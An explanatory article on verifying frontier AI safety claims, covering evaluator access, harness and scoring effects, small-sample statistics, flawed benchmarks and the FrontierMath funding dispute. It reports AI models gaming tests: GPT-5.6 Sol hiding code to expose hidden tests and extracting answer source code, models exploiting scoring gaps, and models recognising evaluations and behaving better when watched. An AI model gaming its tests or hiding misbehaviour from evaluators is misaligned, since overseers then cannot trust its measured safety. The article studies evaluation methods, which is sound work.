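# Why claims about AI safety are hard to verify: missing standard tests, blocked replication and concentrated audit power

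## What does it take to verify a claim about an AI system?

In AI safety, verifying a specific claim about an AI system or its developer means establishing whether the claim is true, using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. Most such claims come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers of "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems that perform at or near the best level currently available. A developer may claim that its model will not help an amateur build a weapon, or that its safeguards withstand attack. Customers, insurers and governments act on such claims, but few can check them.

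Developers arrive at these statements by testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. If the model is capable in a dangerous field, the developer may make it refuse certain requests, and then tests it again before deciding whether to release it.

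When a developer releases a model, it reports the results of its own tests in a document called a system card. The card usually contains scores, a description of the safeguards and the developer's judgement of the risk. It can give little detail about how the developer reached the scores, according to NPR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that some cards mention outside testers without naming them.

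### Who else tests

Several kinds of organisation test models that they did not build:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that dates from 2023, tests frontier models, some of them before release.
- Its US counterpart went by the name CAISI until October 2026 and is now CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official page, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.
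- METR, a non-profit, measures how much models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against the intentions of their developers.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examines models and looks for gaps in developers' own tests.
- SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Gray Swan, a start-up, tracks 17 risk indicators across models and, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays, says that it funds its public assessments itself.

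Outside government, evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for early access to a model, and sometimes for money.

### Claim, evaluation, verification, replication, audit

A claim here is a statement about a system or a company that is either true or false, such as "Model M refused 98 of these 100 requests." "Model M is safe" hardly qualifies, because two people can agree on every fact about M and still disagree about whether it is safe.

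Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises what an AI system can do or tends to do. Unlike verification, it doesn't have to start from a claim. Replication means repeating a test independently to see whether it gives the same result. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified outside party, ending in a stated conclusion about a claim or a standard. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation, verification and audit in much the same way. Their glossary doesn't include replication, but they ask auditors to use reproducible procedures where feasible.

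Suppose a company evaluates its model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publishes a score of 70%. An outsider who runs the benchmark again is replicating the test. Replication becomes verification if the outsider's evidence settles whether 70% was right. An auditor might do all of this and also read the company's records, interview its staff and sign a conclusion. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes the basic question of an audit as whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed".

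Companies use the words more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or provide additional evidence for them. These are different services, because a tester can add useful evidence for a claim without coming close to confirming it.

### Who holds the evidence

A developer can test its own AI system (first-party testing), or an outside organisation can test it (third-party testing). Developers have ready access to the relevant material, and NTIA judged in 2024 that their internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. But people may be more forgiving when they assess their own product, and a developer's safety staff work under pressure to meet a launch date. Outside testers can be free of that conflict of interest but may lack the access they need to reach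 firm conclusions.

The claims an outsider can check depend on how much access they have. With black-box access, a tester sends requests through the kind of interface customers use and sees only the answers. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour), the architecture and the training data. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor may also need compute records, board minutes and interviews with staff. They report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access.

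An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the middle ground. METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists this evaluation as a partnership, but lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, as having no company involvement.

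Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have gained deeper access to developers. An embedded evaluator is a third party whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), both judged that the terms fell short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

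### The parts of a safety claim

Access is of little use to outsiders until they know exactly what to check. The claim "Our model is safe to release" combines several statements, so someone has to specify the version of the system, the property being claimed, the conditions under which it holds, the threshold it must meet and the evidence for it.

The version tested matters because developers keep changing their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints, which are snapshots taken during training, as well as the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint applies to the product only if later training did not change the relevant ability. After release, companies often update a system without letting outsiders assess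 it again.

A single worry about a model can involve two properties that need checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. A model might have this tendency but be caught every time. If a model lacks the tendency, the safeguards could still be useless, and testing the model alone would never reveal that.

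Test conditions include the harness (the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory, time limits and retries) and whether the safeguards are on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's settings. This is harder still when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently than it would unobserved.

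Judging whether a measured result is acceptable requires a threshold. For example, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring, instead of doing the assigned task, 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those figures are enough to rank the two models, but nobody can determine whether 0.8% is low enough for, say, a hospital until someone sets a limit and justifies it.

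Verifying a claim also requires evidence: transcripts, scoring sheets, and a full list of the tests the developer ran, including those with unwelcome results. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer claims that "model M does not give novices meaningful help with a dangerous task". Nobody can check this claim as it stands. Suppose the developer, when pressed, makes it specific and describes a trial in which half the participants used M and half used only a web search.

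| Part | The claim, made specific | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Version | M 1.0, as customers get it | Proof that the version in the trial is the version on sale, and notice of later changes |
| Property | Novices' success at a harmless laboratory task that calls for the same skills | The full task, and enough expertise to judge whether it is a fair stand-in |
| Conditions | 80 people without training in biology, 40 in each group, five days each, safeguards on | The recruitment rules, instructions and settings, and the same model to run them on |
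| Threshold | M adds less than 10 percentage points to the success rate | The reason for choosing 10, and proof that the developer chose it before seeing the results |
| Evidence | 4 of 40 succeed with web search, 6 of 40 with M | Transcripts, scoring sheets, drop-outs, and any other trials that the developer ran |

The success rates are 10% and 15%, so M added 5 points, comfortably under the limit. With groups this small, however, luck plays a large part. The usual rough formula for a 95% confidence interval around a difference between two rates is

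(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. Here it gives 5 points plus or minus about 14.5. The trial is compatible with M being no help at all, and also with M adding 19 points, nearly twice the limit. To bring the upper end of the range below 10 points, at the same success rates, the developer would have needed about 335 people in each group.

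Testing M with its safeguards on also limits what the result can show. If M refused to answer, the novices' failure is evidence about the refusals but provides very little evidence about M's underlying ability, which anyone who gets around the refusals can use. To check the stronger claim that M *could not* help, an outsider needs a version with the safeguards off, which customers cannot get.

### Three conditions, and how they depend on one another

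Suppose a second team tries to check the developer's result by giving M a multiple-choice quiz on biology, and M gets 90% right. This score does not contradict the trial, because knowing the answers is a different property from being able to get a novice through a laboratory task. To resolve a disagreement, the two teams need a common measure, which means testing the same property with the same scoring rule, under conditions similar enough that their results can be compared.

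With an agreed measure, the second team can repeat the trial. Suppose 3 of 40 people succeed with web search and 10 of 40 with M, a gain of 17.5 points. Chance could easily make two honest trials of this size differ by this much. Combined, they show a gain of about 11 points, with a range from just above zero to 22. This suggests that M gives some help, possibly more than the limit allows. The first trial alone would have given the opposite impression. Others must therefore be able to repeat the test, which requires the protocol, the right version of the model, and permission to use it.

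Anyone who repeats the trial must still judge whether the laboratory task was a fair stand-in for the dangerous one, whether 10 points is a sensible limit, and how to treat the participant who gave up on the second day. Competent people will differ on these questions, and an outsider can learn something from how far they differ. Brundage and colleagues use the term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. It can't be measured with only one auditor, so an important claim needs more than one competent judge.

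A single auditor with full access could get the answer right and would then have good reason to believe the claim. Everyone else would be relying on the auditor's word instead of the developer's. This is an improvement if the auditor is independent and careful, but how much of one depends on how deep the audit went.

The three conditions do not work well separately. Without a common measure, a replication that gets a different result may have used a different test, and the developer can always say so. Without replication, a sole auditor's error goes unnoticed. If the auditor's harness cut M off halfway through its answers, M would look harmless, and the finding would stand until someone else ran the trial. Adding auditors does not fix this if they all read the same file, because they still have only one trial of 80 people. And when only one body is allowed to run the test, it has little reason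 to document its method for others to use, so a common measure is slower to appear.

### Unverified and false

The first trial alone neither verified nor refuted the claim that M adds less than 10 points. Many real safety claims are similarly unresolved, but that does not make them false. A developer may have done careful work that it has good reason not to publish. Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A claim based on such material may be true, but a reader outside the company cannot tell it from a careless one.

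Claims that a model *never* does something are especially hard to verify. One well-documented case is enough to refute them, but no number of clean tests can rule out a failure on an untried prompt. Checkable claims therefore usually include a rate and a limit instead of the word "never". But a claim can be narrowed until verifying it is no longer useful. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could quickly verify without making anyone safer.

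## Why do tests of the same model give different results?

Even a narrowly worded safety claim usually rests on a test score, which depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Two careful teams can give the same model the same tasks and publish very different scores, because each team chooses its own harness and its own rule for what counts as success. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies evaluation, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variance.

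### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares a model's efficiency with theirs.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same day and the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

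OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

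The two headline figures for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, changing only the harness moves the result between 54.8% and 99.9%. Effort greatly affects results with the Standard harness but barely affects them with the other.

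ARC Prize treats Standard scores as the comparable ones, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. Provider Adapter scores show how well a model does with memory features built by its own developer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison that mixed the two, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. The comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

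OpenAI recommends that people who compare models use the same settings as its products. This makes some sense for safety tests, because anyone who misuses a model gets the product with its memory intact. If the harness, the software around the model, handicaps it in a test, the model looks less dangerous than it is. But if each developer uses its own harness, the scores also depend on how good that software is. Testers can use a shared harness to rank models, but to judge how dangerous a model could be, they need strong elicitation, which means making a real effort to draw out its best performance.

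### Tools and repeated attempts

Tools change what a test measures. SecureBio first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61.6% on World-Class Biology, a test of specialised biology. OpenAI later corrected it to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports. The 2.4-point difference is nearly as large as the whole gain from GPT-6 Astra to its successor on a different biology test, which SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put at roughly three points.

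The number of attempts matters more. Irregular, a security lab, tested Astra on ten long hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the result in two forms: Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the same figures were six of ten and 27%. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

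1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The 89% figure matters for an attacker who can retry freely, and the 20% figure for someone who needs the job done on the first try.

More attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time.

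Testers can also combine attempts by taking the model's most frequent answer. OpenAI did this with 32 attempts per question when it tested the biological-risk knowledge of GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for biologists. This method raises the score on questions where the correct answer is the model's most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time, and lowers it where a wrong answer is more common.

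### What counts as a correct answer

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or further tuning by OpenAI, but it refuses fewer questions. Infobae reports that Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions on that knowledge test and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Because the two share the same weights, Astra's lower score is poor evidence that it knows less biology.

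OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that refusals may hide. Rosalind scores 85.0% under this rule. OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability on this test is 80%, so the model is above the threshold under this rule and below it under the other. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 60% when refusals count as wrong, 80% when they count as correct, and 75% when they are left out.

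Many tests have another model as the grader, because people cannot read thousands of long answers. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI research skill, for example, a language model checks each trial for cheating and gives the cheats a score of zero. Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when the behaviour under test is rare. Suppose a model answers safely 99% of the time. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of the safe answers as unsafe and misses 10% of the unsafe ones, the measured rate of unsafe answers is

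0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.9%

The true rate is 1%, so most of the reported failures are the grader's errors. OpenAI had a similar problem when it used a second model to judge Astra's actions in a test about seeking permission. Staff who read the transcripts found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the second model and the grader, for example about which file operations needed permission.

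### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself might finish it in minutes.

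When METR ran its set of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

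| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly, although it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the attempt out is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

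METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on which attempts METR detected as cheating and how it scored them. The highest estimate was also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how much the model cheats, so the same model may cheat more in one test than in another. METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a more ordinary kind of uncertainty, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

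The choice of rule could change the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose account the test was meant to check.

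### Ten runs are too few

Even when two teams agree on every setting, chance will make their results differ. If model A succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and model B in 6 of 10, chance alone could explain why B looks twice as good.

The rough formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few runs, so statisticians use an exact one. For A, the lower end is the success rate p at which a model would succeed in 3 or more of 10 runs only 2.5% of the time:

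Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 3 to 10

The 95% interval for A runs from about 7% to 65%. The upper end is the success rate at which A would succeed in 3 or fewer runs only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for B. Both models could have the same true success rate, such as 30%, 50% or 60%, and A could even be better than B.

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, but chance can also produce a gap this large between equally good models. If both succeed 45% of the time, they will differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons, which is too often for a gap of that size to justify ranking one above the other. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

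Extra runs on the same tasks reduce only some of the uncertainty. Running each of Irregular's ten exercises a thousand times would give a precise success rate on those ten, but it would not establish how well the model does on other hacking jobs.

### Can a reader compare companies on biology?

Biological weapons are a good test case because the big developers all report on them, and because OpenAI and Anthropic use thresholds that look alike. Google DeepMind uses a third scale, the "critical capability levels" of its Frontier Safety Framework.

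| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: a novice pursuing a known pathogen | CB-1: making non-novel weapons |
| Upper threshold | Critical: an expert pursuing a novel pathogen | CB-2: making novel weapons |
| Recent judgement | GPT-6.2 Astra is High | Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities |

The evidence behind these judgements differs much more than the definitions do. OpenAI relies partly on question sets with numerical scores. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and biological-risk knowledge. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical.

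Some of OpenAI's tests are private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public. This is sensible because the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

Anthropic relies more on expert judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2. In November, Anthropic reported an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from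 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that the model stayed below CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have put it at CB-2.

Readers cannot use the system cards to tell whose model is more dangerous in biology. OpenAI's percentage on a knowledge test and Anthropic's count of working days measure different things, and each company assigns its own rating, "High" or "CB-1", based on its own evidence. Comparisons within one company are also shaky. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores directly with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

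SecureBio comes closer to a common measure because it runs the same tests on several companies' models. On its Virology Capabilities Test, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested scored about 59% to 62%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 and far above the experts' 21.6%. The comparison is useful, but it covers only knowledge of virology, leaves out refused questions, and doesn't show where either model falls on its developer's scale.

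Safeguards are even harder to compare. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests gives the same model a safety score of 0.943. Both results can be right because the tests used different prompts and set-ups, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very different impression of the product from a buyer who saw only the other.

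Results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. With the separate biology filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a SecureBio test about evading DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had always refused every request. Results can change after release, too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between early October and early November. Most scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%.

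### When a model recognises the test

Two teams could fix all of these settings, run thousands of trials and get the same answer. Both could still be wrong if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is then

(1 − 0.80) × 5% = 1%

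Ten teams that followed the same procedure would all find about 1%, and their agreement would make the figure look solid.

Developers look for this by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "metagaming", and calls it "oversight gaming" if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

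OpenAI's November card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Counting these signs can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote of AI models in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

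Some researchers are less pessimistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things clumsily enough for OpenAI to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour.

But METR had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. If a future model shows much less bad behaviour, METR might therefore become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it and would get the same clean score as a model that had actually improved. In METR's view, traditional tests before release cannot distinguish the two cases, and doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

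## Could today's benchmarks serve as standards?

A score can also be wrong because the benchmark has bad questions or a faulty answer key. A regulator that wrote such a benchmark into a rule would enforce the error.

A benchmark that regulators and auditors can rely on needs:

- valid items, meaning that each task has a right answer and the scoring accepts it
- construct validity, meaning that the score measures the property people take it to measure
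- protection from contamination, so that models have not met the questions or answers in training
- an owner with no stake in the scores
- upkeep, meaning that someone corrects errors and replaces tasks that have become too easy

Much of the evidence on how well benchmarks work comes from programming and mathematics, where right answers should be easiest to tell from wrong ones.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

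SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that come from real bug reports in open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after each of 1,699 candidate tasks was reviewed by three experts. Scores on it became a standard part of model releases.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes re-examining 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that another correct fix could lack. For example, one task's tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another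 name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Broken tasks are likely to be over-represented among those. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks probably accounted for a large part of the remaining gap to 100%.

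OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS said it expected the test to give a clearer signal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those 731 tasks were broken too. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had not flagged. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

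By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If the broken 30% of tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which is why Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

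OpenAI conducted both audits, and a company whose models compete on a test has an interest in blaming the test for their failures. But OpenAI published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified that others can check, and it reported flaws that raise scores as well as ones that lower them.

### What a flawed item does to a score

Suppose a share r of the tasks reject correct solutions, and a share w accept almost anything. A model that solves a share a of the sound tasks will score

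S = (1 − r − w) × a + w

With r = 15% and w = 5%, a model that solves 90% of sound tasks scores 77%, and one that solves 80% scores 69%. The order is right, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8.

A model that remembers the original fixes can also pass tasks whose tests reject other correct solutions. If the weaker model remembers all of these fixes, its score rises by 15 points to 84%, and it overtakes the stronger one. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not spell out, and the model recalled in its chain of thought the software release that had introduced it.

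Which kind of flaw is worse depends on how the score is used. In a test of dangerous abilities, tasks that reject correct answers make a model look safer than it is.

### Questions that models have already seen

Contamination is hard to avoid for SWE-bench Verified because the tasks, the fixes and the surrounding discussion are all public.

To check whether models had already seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach as it went. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so after seeing only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had already seen some of the material, but it does not measure how many points each gained from it, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from the scores.

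Benchmark owners can password-protect their files or add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. Both methods depend on developers taking care. Writing new questions and keeping them private gives better protection, but readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions.

### Good questions about the wrong thing

A benchmark could have 500 perfect, secret questions and still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for properties they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

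If a test of "mathematical reasoning" borrows its questions from an exam taken without calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with. A high score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, on which such models perform poorly.

To find out how benchmark designers deal with this problem, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keywords cut these to 2,189, a language model's screening to 522, and human review to 445. Each of the 445 papers introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about every paper:

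| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from older benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Compared models using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested. This problem is common in safety work because alignment benchmarks often target properties, such as "harmlessness", that have no agreed meaning. Two companies could both pass a harmlessness test and mean different things by the word.

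The review is limited to what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. It also leaves out the private tests that developers run on their own models. Its percentages are approximate, because two experts who independently reviewed 46 of the papers had an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain the low figure for statistical tests. Such tests matter because a gap between two models may be due to chance, as the comparison of ten-run tests showed.

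### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems, many of which would take a research mathematician hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced it in November 2024. It seemed well protected from contamination because the problems were unpublished.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Some had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep their problems secret, without knowing that an AI developer would see them.

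Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its funder and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters asked for that promise in writing. A contributing mathematician answered that even a written promise would be hard to check.

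Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, and for those 50 it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch admitted that it had not consistently told contributors that an AI company was paying, although it had been free to do so.

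The 50 withheld solutions were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently, but the set was still being prepared when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch's lead mathematician, quoted by a commenter, believed the o3 result was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

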